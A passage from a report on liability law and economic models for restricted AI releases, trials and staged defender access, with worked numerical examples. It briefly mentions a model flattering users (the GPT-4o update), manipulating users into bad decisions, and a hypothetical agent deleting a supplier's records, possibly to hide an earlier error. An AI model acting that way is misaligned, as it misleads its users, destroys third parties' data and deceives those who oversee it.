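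He also proposes two changes to negligence law. The first, a *malfunction doctrine*, would let a jury decide a case without further proof of carelessness if a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, or did something closely resembling a crime. This would help people outside the company, who can't see how it trained or tested the model. The second would compensate some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Negligence law often doesn't cover financial loss on its own.

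### The argument for strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Other scholars favour this for AI. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who defends it for catastrophic harm by analogy with the rule for abnormally dangerous activities.

He objects that strict liability takes too little account of benefits that go to other people. Suppose a release would bring $100 million of benefits, of which the developer keeps $20 million, and cause $40 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million and cancel the release, although society would have been $60 million better off with it. Under negligence, the developer would go ahead and the victims would bear the $40 million.

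That argument is strongest for products that many people use. It is much weaker for a developer's internal tests, because outsiders benefit little from them and usually can't protect themselves against them. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for internal testing than for a public chatbot.

Under current US law, people harmed by a restricted release or an internal test may have to prove negligence. Product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, developed around products that companies sell, and Ramakrishnan lists private access and internal deployment among the limits of its scope. The early lawsuits he cites won't settle the question, because they concern chatbots that were open to the public.

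Pistillo quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using those models internally. Unlike the EU's Act, the bill explicitly mentions internal use, so a developer can't avoid this duty by delaying or cancelling a public release. But the duty concerns catastrophes, and most of the harm in trials so far has been far smaller.

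### An agent that deletes a supplier's records

In a hypothetical case, a furniture wholesaler in Belgium joins a free preview of an office agent. The wholesaler gives the agent access to an ordering system it shares with a supplier, a small company, and asks the agent to remove duplicate entries. The agent deletes two years of the supplier's delivery records. The supplier has no backup, spends €30,000 reconstructing the records and loses €50,000 in sales.

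The AI Act's testing rules would not help the supplier. An agent that tidies records isn't high-risk, so the developer didn't need an approved plan or consent from the test's subjects, and the supplier would not have been a subject anyway.

The new product liability rules would not cover the €80,000 either, since the supplier is a company. Even if it were one self-employed person, she could not claim for records she used for work. If the agent had also deleted her private photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering those.

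The supplier would probably pursue the wholesaler first, because the two have a contract and the wholesaler let the agent into the shared system. It could also accuse the developer of negligence, for example if earlier testers had reported similar deletions. Suppose the preview terms limit the developer's liability to €100 and include an indemnity, and that a court would award the supplier its full loss.

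| What the supplier proves | Who pays the supplier | Who bears the €80,000 in the end |
|---|---|---|
| No carelessness or breach of contract | Nobody | The supplier |
| The wholesaler was at fault | The wholesaler | The wholesaler, except for €100 at most |
| The developer was at fault, and the indemnity is invalid | The developer | The developer |
| The developer was at fault, and the indemnity is valid | The developer | The wholesaler, possibly with legal costs |

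The €100 limit mainly hurts the wholesaler, which could have to pay for the developer's mistake if a court enforces the indemnity. The limit never reduces what the supplier receives. Whether a court would enforce the indemnity and whether the supplier can recover its lost sales both depend on national law.

In the United States the supplier would face similar choices, but it is less certain that negligence law covers lost data and sales. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine could help a claim for these losses, because people can legitimately expect an agent not to destroy good records while removing duplicates. His proposal on financial loss might not help, since an honest mistake doesn't resemble serious wrongdoing. It would fit better if the agent had deleted the records to hide an earlier error.

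If the developer had been running the agent itself, and a test had reached the supplier's system by accident, the supplier would have only one company to sue and no wholesaler, cap or indemnity to argue about. But it might not know which company to sue, just as Services Australia didn't know for 83 days.

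## Two economic models of restricted release

Economists have studied whether to have a restricted release at all, and how large or long it should be. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, treat a trial as a way to learn how harmful a system is, while Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, treats early access as a head start for defenders. A trial can serve one of these purposes well and be nearly useless for the other.

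### A trial as a way to learn

In Guerreiro and colleagues' two-period model, nobody knows at the start how harmful an AI system is. In the first period, the developer releases it either to everyone or to a limited number of users. In the second, the developer uses what it has learned to decide between full release and withdrawal.

Each user benefits from the system but may also suffer harm, for example if it manipulates her into bad decisions. Her use also harms other people, users and non-users alike, as when AI-driven social media polarises voters. The total harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users.

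The chance that a trial reveals how harmful the system is equals

$$\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^a,$$

where $m$ is the number of users in the trial, $k$ is the smallest number that guarantees an answer, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The lower $a$ is, the more a small trial teaches. If $k$ is 1,000,000 and $a$ is 0.5, a trial of 10,000 users has a 10% chance of giving an answer, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. Raising the chance to 20% takes 40,000 users.

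Quadrupling the number of trial users quadruples the harm but only doubles the chance of learning whether the system is safe. A small trial can therefore be worthwhile even if each user does more harm than good. Suppose each trial user causes $10 more harm than benefit on average, and finding out whether the system is safe would be worth $2 million, because the developer could then release it if it were.

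| Trial users | Chance of an answer | Expected value of learning | Expected net harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5% | $100,000 | $25,000 | +$75,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | $200,000 | $100,000 | +$100,000 |
| 40,000 | 20% | $400,000 | $400,000 | 0 |
| 250,000 | 50% | $1 million | $2.5 million | −$1.5 million |

With these numbers 10,000 is the best size, although the trial will probably end without an answer.

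The formula is an assumption, and it overstates how much small trials reveal about rare faults. It makes the first few users so informative that some testing is always better than none, unless testing has fixed costs. But doubling a small trial roughly doubles its chance of finding a rare fault, so the early users reveal no more than the later ones. The formula also assumes that the developer is measuring the right thing, which OpenAI was not doing when it tested GPT-4o.

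### Too few trials, and too large

Without regulation, the developer in this model skips testing too readily. It earns the price of every licence it sells, but ignores the harm to others or counts it only as much as one ordinary household would. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer releases the system to everyone at once if the harm it expects to bear is smaller than the price it can charge.

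When the same developer does run a trial, it exposes too many people. In the example, suppose the $10 net harm consists of $40 of harm to others minus $30 of benefit to the user. A developer that had to pay for the harm but expected it to be $35 would see a net cost of only $5 per user. It would then choose a trial of 40,000 users, which is so large that society gains nothing from it. If the developer expected the harm to be $30 or less, it would see no reason to run a trial.

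Users who expect a system to harm them will pay less for it, which gives the developer some reason for caution. In an extension of the model, users ignore the harm to themselves and pay full price, so the developer releases the system even more widely and the outcome is worse. The people who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery behaved much like these users.

### Why taxes on harm fall short

Economists' usual remedy is to charge a company for the harm it does to others, through a tax or damages. In the model, charging for harm that occurs works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. It fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, because the developer expects to pay little and makes its decisions on that basis.

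The regulator could instead charge $40 per user in advance, using its own estimate. The developer's opinion of the immediate harm would then hardly matter, but an optimistic developer would still expect good results from the trial. If it valued an answer at $4 million instead of $2 million, it would again choose 40,000 users. The regulator could correct for this with a higher tax on optimists, but nobody can observe a company's real expectations, and every developer would claim to be a pessimist to pay less. A single tax rate would be right only on average.

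If a developer can't be charged more than its revenue, it may release a system that is too dangerous even when it shares the regulator's beliefs, because it won't pay the full cost of a catastrophe. Under a capped tax paid in advance, it would make the right final release decision but run too large a trial.

### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator limit the number of users instead of controlling prices. The regulator first decides whether the system needs a trial and, if so, sets the limit. After reviewing the trial results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

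A limit on trial size works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants a trial of at least the right size. With a limit of 10,000, they all choose exactly 10,000.

The model's answer depends on the regulator being right, because success is measured by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator greatly overestimated the harm, it would keep a good system off the market, and this would still be the best outcome by the model's measure. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree much.

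An inconclusive trial also rules out releasing a system that was too risky to release before, because beliefs about its risk stay the same. In the example, the trial is inconclusive nine times out of ten. Amsterdam applied a similar rule when it could not show that Smart Check was fair, but the city could have run another test, which a model with only two periods doesn't allow.

### A trial as a head start

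In Gans's model, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in August 2026, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. Early access to an AI model gives the bank time to remove flaws before the attack begins.

The bank may not use that time well. A breach can also hurt others, such as its customers, so the bank may skip repairs that would be worthwhile for everyone together. How hard it works on repairs depends on its liability for the harm. Most disputes about AI trials instead concern what the developer owes.

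Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even when the bank has a head start. Full liability would make the bank count all the harm, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair flaws quickly has a reason to hurry, so the bank's extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a breach would cost $100 million in total, and the chance of one depends on what each side does.

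| | Attacker works at a normal pace | Attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Bank spends $4 million on defence | 20% | 24% |
| Bank spends $10 million on defence | 10% | 16% |

Suppose also that the attacker hurries only if doing so raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. A bank that pays half the cost of a breach spends $4 million on defence, because spending another $6 million would save it only $5 million. Hurrying would then raise the attacker's chance of success by just four points, so the attacker doesn't hurry. The expected total cost, including the defence, is $24 million.

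A bank that pays the full cost spends $10 million. The attacker now gains six points by hurrying, so it does, and the expected total is $26 million. The breach is less likely, but society has spent an extra $6 million to prevent $4 million of harm. The bank can't save money by cutting back, because spending only $4 million against a hurrying attacker would bring the total to $28 million.

If the bank can do all this work before the attacker gets the model, the attacker can't respond by hurrying, so the higher spending cuts the chance of a breach to 10% and the total to $20 million. Full liability is then the better choice. Gans finds that when the bank's initial exposure is small, a longer window never lowers the best level of liability, and a long enough window makes full liability best.

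### Withhold, stage or release

A long window also delays access for everyone else. Gans therefore treats the window and the level of liability as a joint choice, and the best policy can be to withhold the model, stage access to it or release it immediately. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case can be for a shorter window and weaker liability.

Another invented example shows all three outcomes. Suppose immediate release would lead to $20 million of expected harm from breaches, and each month of head start halves that harm. Each month of delay also loses a fifth of the value of public release.

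| Value of public release today | Balance if released now | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | −$15 million | −$6 million | −$2 million | −$0.5 million | Withhold |
| $15 million | −$5 million | +$2 million | +$4 million | +$3.5 million | Stage for 2 months |
| $60 million | +$40 million | +$38 million | +$31 million | +$21.5 million | Release now |

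Gans finds that when a better AI model makes searching more productive for both sides, staged access is the best policy in more cases, but the restriction need not last longer. A likely reason is that a better model also lets the bank finish its repairs sooner.

### Why the gap matters more than the level

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a similar model that includes the steps each side must take. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the software, which often reveals the flaw.

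Giving both sides a better model doesn't let the defender catch up, because the defender has more steps to complete. Suppose each side attempts one step per day, and each attempt succeeds half the time, except releasing the patch, which always works. On average, the defender needs seven days to release a patch, and the attacker needs four to have an exploit ready. If both sides have a perfect model, the defender needs four days and the attacker two, so the attacker still finishes first. If only the defender has the perfect model, both need four days on average.

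In this model, public release and withholding create no such gap because both leave the attacker and defenders with equal tools. Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders early access is the developer's best choice across the range of estimates they tried. Those estimates came from a panel of language models, so they are weaker evidence than measurements of how fast people find and patch flaws. The result also holds only if the attacker stays a generation behind during the early-access period.

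### What Glasswing was for

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of a beta test. They recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about its risks. They write that Anthropic designed Glasswing to generate information about risks before wider deployment.

The programme fits Gans's model much better. Anthropic's stated aim was to give defenders a head start, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) also describes the access as intended for defensive work. Anthropic did learn from its partners, for instance that open-source maintainers could not keep up with the reports. But the main danger was misuse, and Anthropic could learn little about that from partners it had chosen because it trusted them.

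| | A trial to learn | A head start |
|---|---|---|
| Best participants | People who resemble later users | Organisations whose repairs protect the most people |
| Reason to end it | There is an answer, or more testing isn't worth the harm | Users have installed the repairs, or attackers have caught up |
| Effect of a leak | Adds users whom nobody is observing | Gives attackers the model |

A developer with both aims should say which one it is pursuing when it gives a particular group access. Otherwise it can present a release to 50 security teams as evidence that the model is safe for millions of people.

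### What the head start achieved

Mosk compared 13 American organisations that had Mythos Preview, including Anthropic, with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded companies, those with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company each month. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported to them.

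The share of the companies' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4% to 0.5%, but only because the companies disclosed more flaws. The number of exploited flaws didn't change. For example, if a company's disclosures rise from 1,000 flaws to 2,800 and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share falls by the same amount.

The finding is still useful, because disclosing so many more flaws could have helped attackers, and Mosk finds no sign that it did. A head start should also help mainly once attackers have similar models, so exploitation in the first month or so after disclosure can't yet show whether it has helped. The comparison also has weaknesses, because Anthropic did not choose its partners at random and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. A second comparison, with large companies outside China, gave similar results but had to stop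 before the June expansion.

Independent researchers also changed what they worked on. Many of them earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, and those without Mythos Preview had to compete with in-house teams that had it. Researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Companies without access therefore gained some protection as skilled people moved to their software. Gans models a single bank, and Landolt and colleagues model a single defender, so neither model includes this effect.

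### Leaks, rivals and slow repairs

Gans's argument for full liability depends on the attacker not having access to the model during the window. A leak ends the window early, perhaps without the bank knowing. If a programme planned for six months has a 10% chance of leaking at the end of each month, defenders can expect about 4.7 months of exclusive access. Someone outside Glasswing reportedly had access to Mythos Preview on the first day. After a leak the attacker can hurry again, so full liability may again do more harm than good.

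Rival models limit the window in a similar way. If a developer plans to restrict its model for 12 months but anyone can download an equally capable one after six, the last six months delay public access without giving defenders an advantage. Competition also weakens two-stage approval, because withdrawing one company's system prevents little harm if customers can switch to an equally dangerous one.

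Slow repairs are a problem even if nothing leaks. The bank in Gans's model repairs what it finds, but many organisations don't manage to. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, that most institutions have nothing set up to handle so many flaws and nobody clearly responsible for how quickly they are fixed.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue in which each flaw attracts more attackers until someone patches it. Improving only discovery or only patching is not enough if the other can't keep up with the attackers. If a team finds ten flaws a week and fixes eight, its backlog grows by two a week. An AI model that doubles the team's discoveries without speeding up repairs raises that growth to twelve. The extra discoveries make the team safer if it was going to face those flaws anyway, but less safe if its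 reports or unfinished patches show attackers where to look.

Landolt and colleagues do model slow installation, with the harm from an exploit shrinking gradually as users install the patch. Mosk could see when companies released fixes but not when users installed them, so this part of the head start remains unmeasured.

### Who bears the harm

In both main models, the best policy is the one with the greatest total benefit net of harm. Guerreiro and colleagues can set aside who gains and who loses because they assume the government could offset these differences with payments. On that assumption, the trial of 10,000 users is worthwhile because its expected value of $200,000 exceeds its expected harm of $100,000, even if one family suffers most of the harm. The patients, welfare applicants and companies that bore the risks of real trials received no such payments.

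The model also omits unequal access. It has only one bank, so making that bank safer always helps, because the attacker can't switch to a second bank that lacks early access.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Testing a system is useful only if the regulator can still act on the results. When a release can't be reversed, the regulator under Guerreiro and colleagues' policy makes a single choice, allowing the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbidding it otherwise. A limited release of downloadable files is nearly irreversible, since the first user can copy them for everyone else.

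Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that development itself is irreversible, because people can't unlearn knowledge such as how to build a bomb. They also drop the assumption that a trial gives everyone the same information. The developer learns in private, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or whether there was anything to learn. They look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

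That rule is a fixed fee and a hard limit. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for going further. The regulator can leave the developer alone there because the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, so if the developer becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*, where a developer becomes confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 20% chance of causing an accident at each stage. After three stages without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 5.4%. This reassures the developer enough to continue, but a regulator that would accept no more than 1% would need to see 11 stages without an accident.

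A limit that never moved would permanently hold back safe technologies. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator is also learning, the limit should move, but only when the regulator's own beliefs change, not when the developer becomes more confident. In an AI trial, the regulator would allow 1,000 users at first and 10,000 once it had evidence it trusted. Anthropic made the same expansion to its browser preview in three weeks, on its own judgement. A regulator would need staff who can test a system themselves, which few governments have.

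### When faster adoption teaches more

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty about the dangers of AI is a reason to delay its adoption. If people learn about those dangers simply as time passes, it makes sense to wait until they know more. But according to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary of a 2024 article by Gans, he argued that faster adoption can be right if people learn by using a technology and can reverse its adoption.

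Suppose it takes 100,000 months of use, added up over all users, to discover a fault. That takes ten months with 10,000 users and one month with 100,000. Total use before discovery is the same in both cases, so the harm should be about the same too. The larger release leads to a repair nine months earlier, and 90,000 more people have had the benefits in the meantime.

The result depends on how learning grows with use. Under the formula $(m/k)^a$, the developer learns less from each additional user than from the one before, so learning faster causes more harm. The result also depends on how quickly the developer can act. If a repair takes a month, the larger group adds 100,000 months of use during the wait, which doubles its exposure to the fault, while the smaller group adds only 10,000.

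Because so many people had its GPT-4o update, OpenAI learned within days that the update was too flattering, and it could restore the earlier version in about 24 hours. Fast adoption makes sense in roughly this situation, although restoring the earlier version could not undo what people had already done on the update's advice. An agent that sends a client's passport to a stranger does harm that no later version can repair, so it needs to start with a small group, even if its developer would learn more from a larger one.
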